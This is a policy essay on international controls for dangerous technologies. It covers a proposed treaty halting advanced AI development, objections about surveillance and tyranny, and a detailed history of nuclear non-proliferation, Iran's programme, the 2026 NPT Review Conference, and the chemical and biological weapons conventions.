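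The most controversial part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues is a ban on some research. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a lasting halt work.

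The draft would require less of the stronger party than the 1946 plan did, because neither leading state would have to disarm first and both would sit on the council from the start. It would also leave chips under national control instead of transferring them to an international owner. People could keep using existing AI models, which limits what the treaty could achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having models of a given strength in the world. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second accumulates every month.

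The drafters want the halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. They admit that neither government was worried enough to agree to it in 2025. They also expect that a country outside the treaty, or a secret project in a member country, could defeat it, and that leaders might then abandon the treaty to build superintelligence first. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

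### Abuse of power

Bostrom raises the objection that a body strong enough to stop any state from using a forbidden technology might also be strong enough to prevent people from removing it. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and help an intolerant majority find people with unpopular beliefs. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, there might be no other country left as an example of a different way to live. The objection is harder to dismiss because Bostrom allows that a single dominant superpower could provide the necessary control, whether or not it acted legitimately.

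Bostrom replies that engineers could design a surveillance system that required several independent bodies to approve its use and showed officials only the information they needed. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a cruder one from being built in panic after an attack. He concedes that nobody yet knows how likely such safeguards are to work. The safeguards would also have to keep working under future officials for as long as the system existed.

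Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a greater danger of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their reply has some force, because the treaty would track chips and the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills, not the whole population. But it depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely with current methods. It is also hard to apply to biology, where the Type 1 threat would require watching far more people.

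One can treat permanent tyranny as another catastrophe and add its probability to the yearly risk. Suppose an authority cut the chance of a technological disaster from 1% a year to 0.1%, but had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance of a century without either would be 55%, compared with 37% without the authority. If the chance of tyranny were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding both would fall to 33%, slightly worse than with no authority. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

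### Getting there

Creating even a trustworthy authority could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Rival states might fight over who would run it, or one might attack before the new rules took away its advantage. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* shows why a dangerous transition could still be worthwhile: a one-off risk lowers the chance of survival once, while a yearly risk keeps lowering it. Suppose that creating an authority carried a 10% chance of catastrophe but then cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. After about 12 years, people would be more likely to have survived with the authority than without it. If it cut the yearly risk only to 0.5%, this would take about 21 years.

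The calculation assumes the attempt succeeds. A failed attempt, like the one in 1946, can increase mistrust or reveal secrets without reducing risk.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited until the danger was obvious, though support for drastic measures would then be much greater. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it. He also points out that both Cold War superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war and could have reduced it by giving up most of their weapons, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He suggests building the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused. That would save time in an emergency, but people would face some of the danger of tyranny as soon as the system was ready.

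### The authority's own lifespan

An authority can also collapse. If the chance of collapse were 0.5% each year, it would be more likely than not to collapse within 139 years, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be below 1%. The 0.5% is an illustration, though researchers have measured how long real international organisations last. Eubanks's result also applies here, so an authority could last for ever only if it became steadily harder to destroy.

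A defender can reply that an authority does not have to last forever to be worth having. If it removed the danger completely while it lasted, and the 1% yearly risk returned when it collapsed, people would have about an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century, compared with 37% without it. Over a thousand years, their chance would be only about 1%. A temporary halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would not need to last nearly as long. At the same rate of collapse, it would have an 86% chance of lasting thirty years.

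One authority may be safer than several. If ten regional authorities each controlled access to a deadly pathogen, a failure by any one of them could release it. Eubanks shows that something can have a real chance of lasting for ever if people keep adding independent copies and replacing any that fail, but this works only where a single surviving copy is enough. Backups would be more useful for replacing an authority that had collapsed, for instance if member states kept trained inspectors and copies of its records. The planners of 1946 wanted to spread the atomic plants among several countries for a similar reason.

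Making a world authority less likely to collapse also makes it harder to protect people if it becomes tyrannical. A fixed term, a right to withdraw or a power for members to dissolve the authority would help people escape it, but a government that wanted to build the forbidden weapon could use the same provisions.

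## The nuclear record: materials, inspections and spread

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Four states had the bomb when he spoke. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had exploded a device but not built an arsenal. The six include Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. Today there are nine. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record impressive by historical standards, because analysts in the 1960s feared that far more states would have the bomb.

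However, the forecasts are a poor measure of what controls achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he was warning of what would happen if diplomacy failed. Forecasters of the time also tended to count the states that could build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one. The rate of spread is a better guide. Six states acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The rate fell from one new state every four years to one every fourteen. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because the states with the most money and the strongest motives built weapons first.

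### The hard step

The basic physics of a nuclear explosion has been public for decades, but a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs in nature in useful amounts. The wartime Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, and more than four-fifths of that went toward the plants that made these two materials.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To extract it, engineers dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. The fuel is so radioactive that they work by remote control behind thick shielding. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb. Reactors give off so much heat that a secret one of any significant size is hard to hide from satellites.

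Enrichment used to be just as conspicuous. The main American method, gaseous diffusion, forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and each barrier could raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. That ratio is nearly 1,900 times higher in bomb-grade uranium than in natural uranium, so the gas had to pass through at least 1,750 barriers in succession. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. If a centrifuge raises the ratio by 30%, the same increase takes about 29 steps, and centrifuges use roughly one-fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment. Iran fitted a centrifuge plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

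The secret part of the work can be smaller still if a state has already enriched its uranium in the open. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its measure of the material needed for one uranium bomb. By Holdren's figures, producing that much at 93% enrichment takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, but only about 160 from 60% uranium. If each centrifuge did five units a year, 160 machines could do this in ten weeks. Such a small workshop would be hard to find, so inspectors depend on knowing where the 60% material is.

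### A regime built from repairs

The first American policy was secrecy. A 1946 law stopped the government from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949 anyway, and Britain did so in 1952. The Baruch Plan for international ownership had already collapsed, so in December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal, "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would receive nuclear help if they promised to use it peacefully. The IAEA followed in 1957, but its inspectors could visit only the plants and material that a government had placed under safeguards, usually because a supplier insisted. The government could run other plants without inspection. Atoms for Peace also trained scientists and spread research reactors, which increased the number of countries that could attempt a bomb.

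After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

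The treaty also required a new kind of inspection, because checking individual plants could not show that a whole country was keeping its promise. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the IAEA introduced in the early 1970s, a government reports all the nuclear material in the country, and inspectors check its accounts by counting items, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras. Measurement error limits how small a loss they can detect. A more serious weakness was that inspectors spent nearly all their time on what the government had declared.

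India's test in May 1974 exposed a different gap. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, both provided for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful, and it had not broken the treaty because it had never joined. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union and France, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines listed goods that members would export only under safeguards, and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The guidelines are voluntary, and the group acts by consensus. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India.

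Iraq then showed that a state could cheat while belonging to the treaty. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers discovered that its scientists had been working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. One of their methods used giant electromagnets. The Americans had abandoned this method after the Second World War as too inefficient, and few people outside Iraq were looking for such an old technique.

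Governments tightened nuclear controls in three ways after Iraq. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its rules to dual-use goods, such as advanced machine tools. The IAEA also began asking for the design of a new plant as soon as a government decided to build it. Under the old rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), governments normally had to provide the design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The third change, in 1997, was an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. Under it, a government reports more of its nuclear activities, such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared as nuclear sites. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but adopting one is voluntary.

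All these measures dealt mainly with governments. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He and a network of traders later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and front companies in countries with weak export laws. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires countries to outlaw such trade by private parties, control their exports and guard their nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Unlike the earlier measures, it bound every UN member, whether or not that country agreed. But it created no inspectors, and its oversight committee relies largely on governments'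 own reports.

### One state that disarmed and one that left

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them up. It made six simple bombs with uranium from its own enrichment plant, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the plant's operating records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. The check went well largely because the government wanted to convince the inspectors and opened its records and sites to them.

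The treaty gave South Africa a respectable way to disarm, but the decision to disarm had other causes. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. One therefore can't credit the safeguards with the decision.

Inspectors in North Korea detected undeclared plutonium work but could not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency demanded to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United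 States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

North Korea is the only country to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the only one to have joined as a non-nuclear state and later tested a bomb. Since its violation was already public, better detection would have made little difference. China, its neighbour and main trading partner, feared its collapse, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The freeze still helped, because it stopped a reactor that would have kept producing plutonium.

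### Iran, from discovery to lost knowledge

Since Iran's secret programme became public in 2002, a series of political deals has determined what inspectors could see there.

| Period | What inspectors could see in Iran |
|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared sites, with wider access because Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Declared sites only, for the most part |
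| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared sites, wider access under the Additional Protocol, and centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared sites, but no centrifuge workshops and no Additional Protocol access |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Nothing at first, then many of the sites that had escaped attack |
| Since 28 February 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant |

The first arrangement failed when Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council had passed six resolutions by 2010 and imposed sanctions, but Iran continued enrichment. In 2009 Western governments revealed the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had told the agency about only days earlier.

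The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile to 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors also watched the workshops that made centrifuges, so that Iran could not easily equip a secret plant. Verifying the deal and applying the Additional Protocol cost the agency about €10.4 million a year, according to the IAEA (2025). Several of the limits were due to end after 10 or 15 years, so the negotiators had designed the deal as a delay.

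After the American withdrawal, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. It ended the Additional Protocol arrangement in February 2021 and started enriching to 60% two months later. Ordinary inspections continued almost daily, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports, so the agency could still track the declared uranium. By 13 June 2025 it estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium in all. About 440 kilograms of this was enriched to 60% and contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb.

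On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because it had never properly explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked. But Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore earlier UN resolutions against Iran. On 20 November the agency's board demanded details of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

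The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but inspectors have since visited only Bushehr, in June and September. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, but the agency cancelled its first visit there when the attacks began, and in June 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60% uranium probably survived the 2025 strikes. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of it is at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency identified tunnels at Isfahan as a storage place, and in February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance.

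In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). On 13 November the agency reported that it had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted it. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, proposed returning inspectors gradually, but Iran argues that it does not owe full access while the United States threatens to attack.

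The bombing thus badly damaged a large, mostly visible programme and left what remains mostly hidden. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether the programme is closer to a bomb now than it was before. The strikes clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but a small workshop would be enough to enrich Iran's 60% material to weapons grade. The strikes also created a problem for inspectors elsewhere. Iran's accusation that its attackers used the agency's legal authority as cover is self-serving, but other governments can see that an adverse finding came one day before the bombing and that inspection did not protect the inspected sites.

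Iran may also leave the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that parliament was considering the question in November. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that members have already registered withdrawal bills, and that the chairman of the national security committee said parliament could pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. It also reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to withdraw.

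### The 2026 Review Conference

Iran was also the main reason that the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference ended without agreement on 22 May 2026. The final draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a separate decision on improving the review process.

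The text had already shrunk from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the last. The five recognised nuclear powers, who disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), these included a successor to New START and a halt to producing bomb material. References to North Korea's programme were also removed, apparently because Russia objected. Other states managed to keep the passages supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

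The treaty has survived failed review conferences before. The 2005 conference produced no agreement, but the 2010 conference did, as Godsberg reported at the time in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document*. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three failures in a row are new. The immediate causes differed. The United States blocked the text in 2015 over a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Goodman and Chatham House both conclude that members should stop expecting the review to settle regional conflicts.

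Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, is more worried, because governments still praise the treaty but do little to carry out its promises. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has responded to such worries by saying that the legal obligations remain. Both are right, but the obligations depend on non-nuclear states still thinking the bargain is worthwhile. If those states begin to hedge, for instance by building enrichment plants they do not need, that will be a more serious sign of decline than a missing document. The next conference is in 2031.

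### Why so few states have the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of several explanations for the limited spread of nuclear weapons, and its members' record offers evidence both for and against it. Nearly every non-nuclear member has kept its promise not to build a bomb, but most did not want one, and states that did could refuse to sign, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. Iraq and Libya signed and cheated. The treaty still made cheating harder, because both countries had to work in secret and buy through middlemen, which was slow and expensive. Researchers have used statistical studies to try to separate the treaty's effect from the preferences of the states that joined.

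American protection may explain much of the restraint among richer countries, including Japan and West Germany. South Korea, for example, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. Washington then threatened to end its support, and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The alliance gave the United States leverage and the treaty let inspectors check the result, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them. But American protection does not explain every case. Britain and France built bombs while they were American allies, and Sweden considered building one but gave up the idea without any formal guarantee.

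Technical difficulty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than cost has. Pakistan and North Korea were poor and still built them. Libya bought centrifuge parts and even a bomb design from Khan's network, but it never got an enrichment plant working before it gave up its program in 2003.

Force has had mixed results in stopping nuclear programs. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq afterwards expanded its secret enrichment work. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. It is too early to tell whether force has worked against Iran.

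Luck also played a part. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's enrichment programme only because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If he had waited a few years, Iraq might have become the tenth nuclear state, in the world's main oil region, and people would now view the treaty's history very differently.

Individual cases can show what changed a government's mind, sometimes in convincing detail, but the causes worked together, so no one can infer from these cases how many states would have the bomb without the treaty. The record weakens von Neumann's premise that states must settle their quarrels before they accept strong controls, since the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty during the Cold War. They cooperated again at the 1985 Review Conference, when their arsenals were near their peak. However, they were limiting other countries more than themselves,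 which is much easier for rivals to agree on.

### A permanent rule with temporary controls

The central promise of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not changed since 1968, and the IAEA has survived since 1957. Unlike CoCom, neither had to close and start again when the Cold War ended. The nuclear regime would be well on its way to qualifying as a durable solution if that only required keeping the same rule and inspectorate. But the safeguards of 1990 could not have caught another weapons programme like Iraq's, and the export rules of 2000 did not stop Khan. Governments had to redesign the safeguards and export rules repeatedly, so the regime fits the description of continuing measures better.

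The repairs were also late. The suppliers took four years to publish guidelines after India's test, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Khan's network made its first sales to Iran in 1987, some 17 years before Resolution 1540. The system survived these delays because making bomb material took most countries many years. Iraq had worked on enrichment for much of the 1980s and still had no bomb when the war began. Relying on slow repairs would be much less safe with a technology that spreads in months, and centrifuges have already shortened the time available to repair nuclear controls.

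Some gaps remain because no government or agency has the power to close them. The IAEA cannot impose the Additional Protocol, so Iran could stop applying it in 2021 when relations worsened. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 showed that a state could build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave. Later conferences discussed making this harder but agreed on nothing binding, and Iran could still leave with three months' notice.

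## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of enriched uranium, so inspectors cannot track one scarce material from the mine to the warhead. Waterworks buy chlorine by the tonne, and a vaccine factory has equipment that could grow anthrax. A government that banned the ingredients would have to close much of its chemical or pharmaceutical industry. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) therefore ban the weapons but not the industries. The CWC has an inspectorate with several hundred staff, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modelled on the IAEA. The BWC has only a support office of a few people. Comparing the two treaties gives some evidence about whether inspection matters, but the evidence is weak because the treaties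 also differ in other ways.

### A ban on purposes

The CWC defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. Under the "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* lists four permitted purposes: peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. The BWC has a similar rule for microbes and toxins.

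According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the drafters meant the definition to cover unknown and future chemicals as well as known ones. This mattered in 2026, when five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It was not on any of the convention's lists. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias explained that this made no difference, because any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon.

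The criterion also avoids von Neumann's objection that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones, because it does not depend on separating them. The drawback is that somebody has to judge intentions. The BWC allows protective research, for example, and a laboratory that grows a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine may do much the same work as a weapons laboratory.

Governments also have to keep interpreting the exceptions. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and the gas killed more than 100 of them. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but its members disagreed for years about whether this exception covered such gases. In 2021 a majority voted that it did not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of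 warfare. OPCW experts have confirmed that several samples from Ukrainian battlefields contained the tear gas CS.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

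The programme nearly became public in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation under the BWC's consultation clause, but nobody could make the Soviet government let investigators in. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Some prominent American scientists thought the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

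Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of the programme. The Soviet Union had by then been in breach of the treaty for 14 years. Western governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

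Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. If his colleagues believed the same, the lack of inspection may have encouraged the violation as well as concealing it. But this is one man's memory, and it makes his part in the programme look better.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years in a dispute over military laboratories, and Russia has never opened its own to outsiders. The American government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

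### The failed protocol of 2001

The BWC's members began studying verification in 1991 and negotiating an additional agreement, or protocol, in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 210 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. An international staff would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

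The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, that visits could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and that the agreement could weaken export controls. The first two objections could both be true, because visitors might see a company's valuable production strain and still be unable to tell whether its fermenters had grown anthrax the month before. Several governments had run trial inspections to see what visitors could detect. Other countries also had reservations about the draft, but the American decision ended the negotiations.

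The members did not create another group with a mandate to discuss verification until 2022. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics for the group, including compliance, scientific developments and help for countries under attack. The group made modest progress at its February 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Six months later, officials calculated that 93.5% of the draft was settled or nearly settled.

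The draft would not give the BWC inspectors, however. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the disputed passages on verification concern what future discussions might cover. Under the draft, members would also set up one mechanism to review new science and another to promote cooperation. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement. A few individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against the use of chemical and biological weapons. Even an agreement in December would leave members much further from an inspection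 system than they were a quarter of a century ago, when they had a complete one on paper.

### How chemical inspection works

A country that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and the parts of its civilian industry that the treaty covers. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, help determine how closely the OPCW watches that industry, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. In 2025 inspectors made 200 visits to industrial and other declared sites in 39 countries.

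| Category | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close relatives with little or no other use | Sarin, mustard agent, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use | Certain ingredients of nerve agents | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Risky chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 10 |
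| Other plants | Large producers of unlisted organic chemicals | Factories with equipment that a weapon-maker could adapt | 130 |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection. On a routine visit, inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with what the government has declared, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Each year they can visit only a small share of the several thousand sites open to them. The OPCW plans 210 of these inspections in 2026, but Arias warned in March that rising travel costs and poor security might make that impossible.

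Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites, so the drafters added "challenge" inspections for secret ones. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government can still delay entry to the site for several days and cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

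No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although several accused others of cheating. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but potential cheats could also have noticed that nobody was willing to request one.

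The OPCW has a much clearer record of supervising destruction. Its inspectors stayed at the destruction plants during operations and watched the process in person and through cameras. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a sarin-filled rocket, on 7 July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). Eight countries had declared such weapons, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Russia's 39,967 tonnes, which it finished destroying in September 2017, made up 55% of the total. The United States finished eleven years after its final deadline under the treaty.

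Inspection was only one reason these weapons disappeared. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts. But inspectors let each country see that the other was actually destroying its weapons. This was especially useful because the work took decades and continued after relations between them had collapsed.

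### Syria

Syria joined the CWC under pressure. In August 2013 its army killed more than 1,400 people with sarin near Damascus, by the count in the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The United States threatened to attack, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed and destroyed them during the country's civil war. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

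From 2014 inspectors identified 26 outstanding problems with Syria's declaration, some involving large quantities of weapons that might be missing from it. Bashar al-Assad's government also kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. A joint UN-OPCW investigation blamed the government for that attack, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the CWC's members gave the OPCW itself the task of identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which, according to Newsday, they had never done to a member before. Assad still did not reveal the rest of his programme.

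Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these, interviewed former weapons experts, and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) confirms that they also discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that month, some of the type used in the 2013 attack.

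Even with a cooperative government, inspectors can arrive too late. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old chemical weapons programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders, and the government opened an investigation.

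Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage sites, an ingredient of nerve agents and some empty munitions. It regained its voting rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In early November inspectors identified equipment probably used to produce or deploy chemical weapons, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported. Land mines and missing records are slowing the search, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

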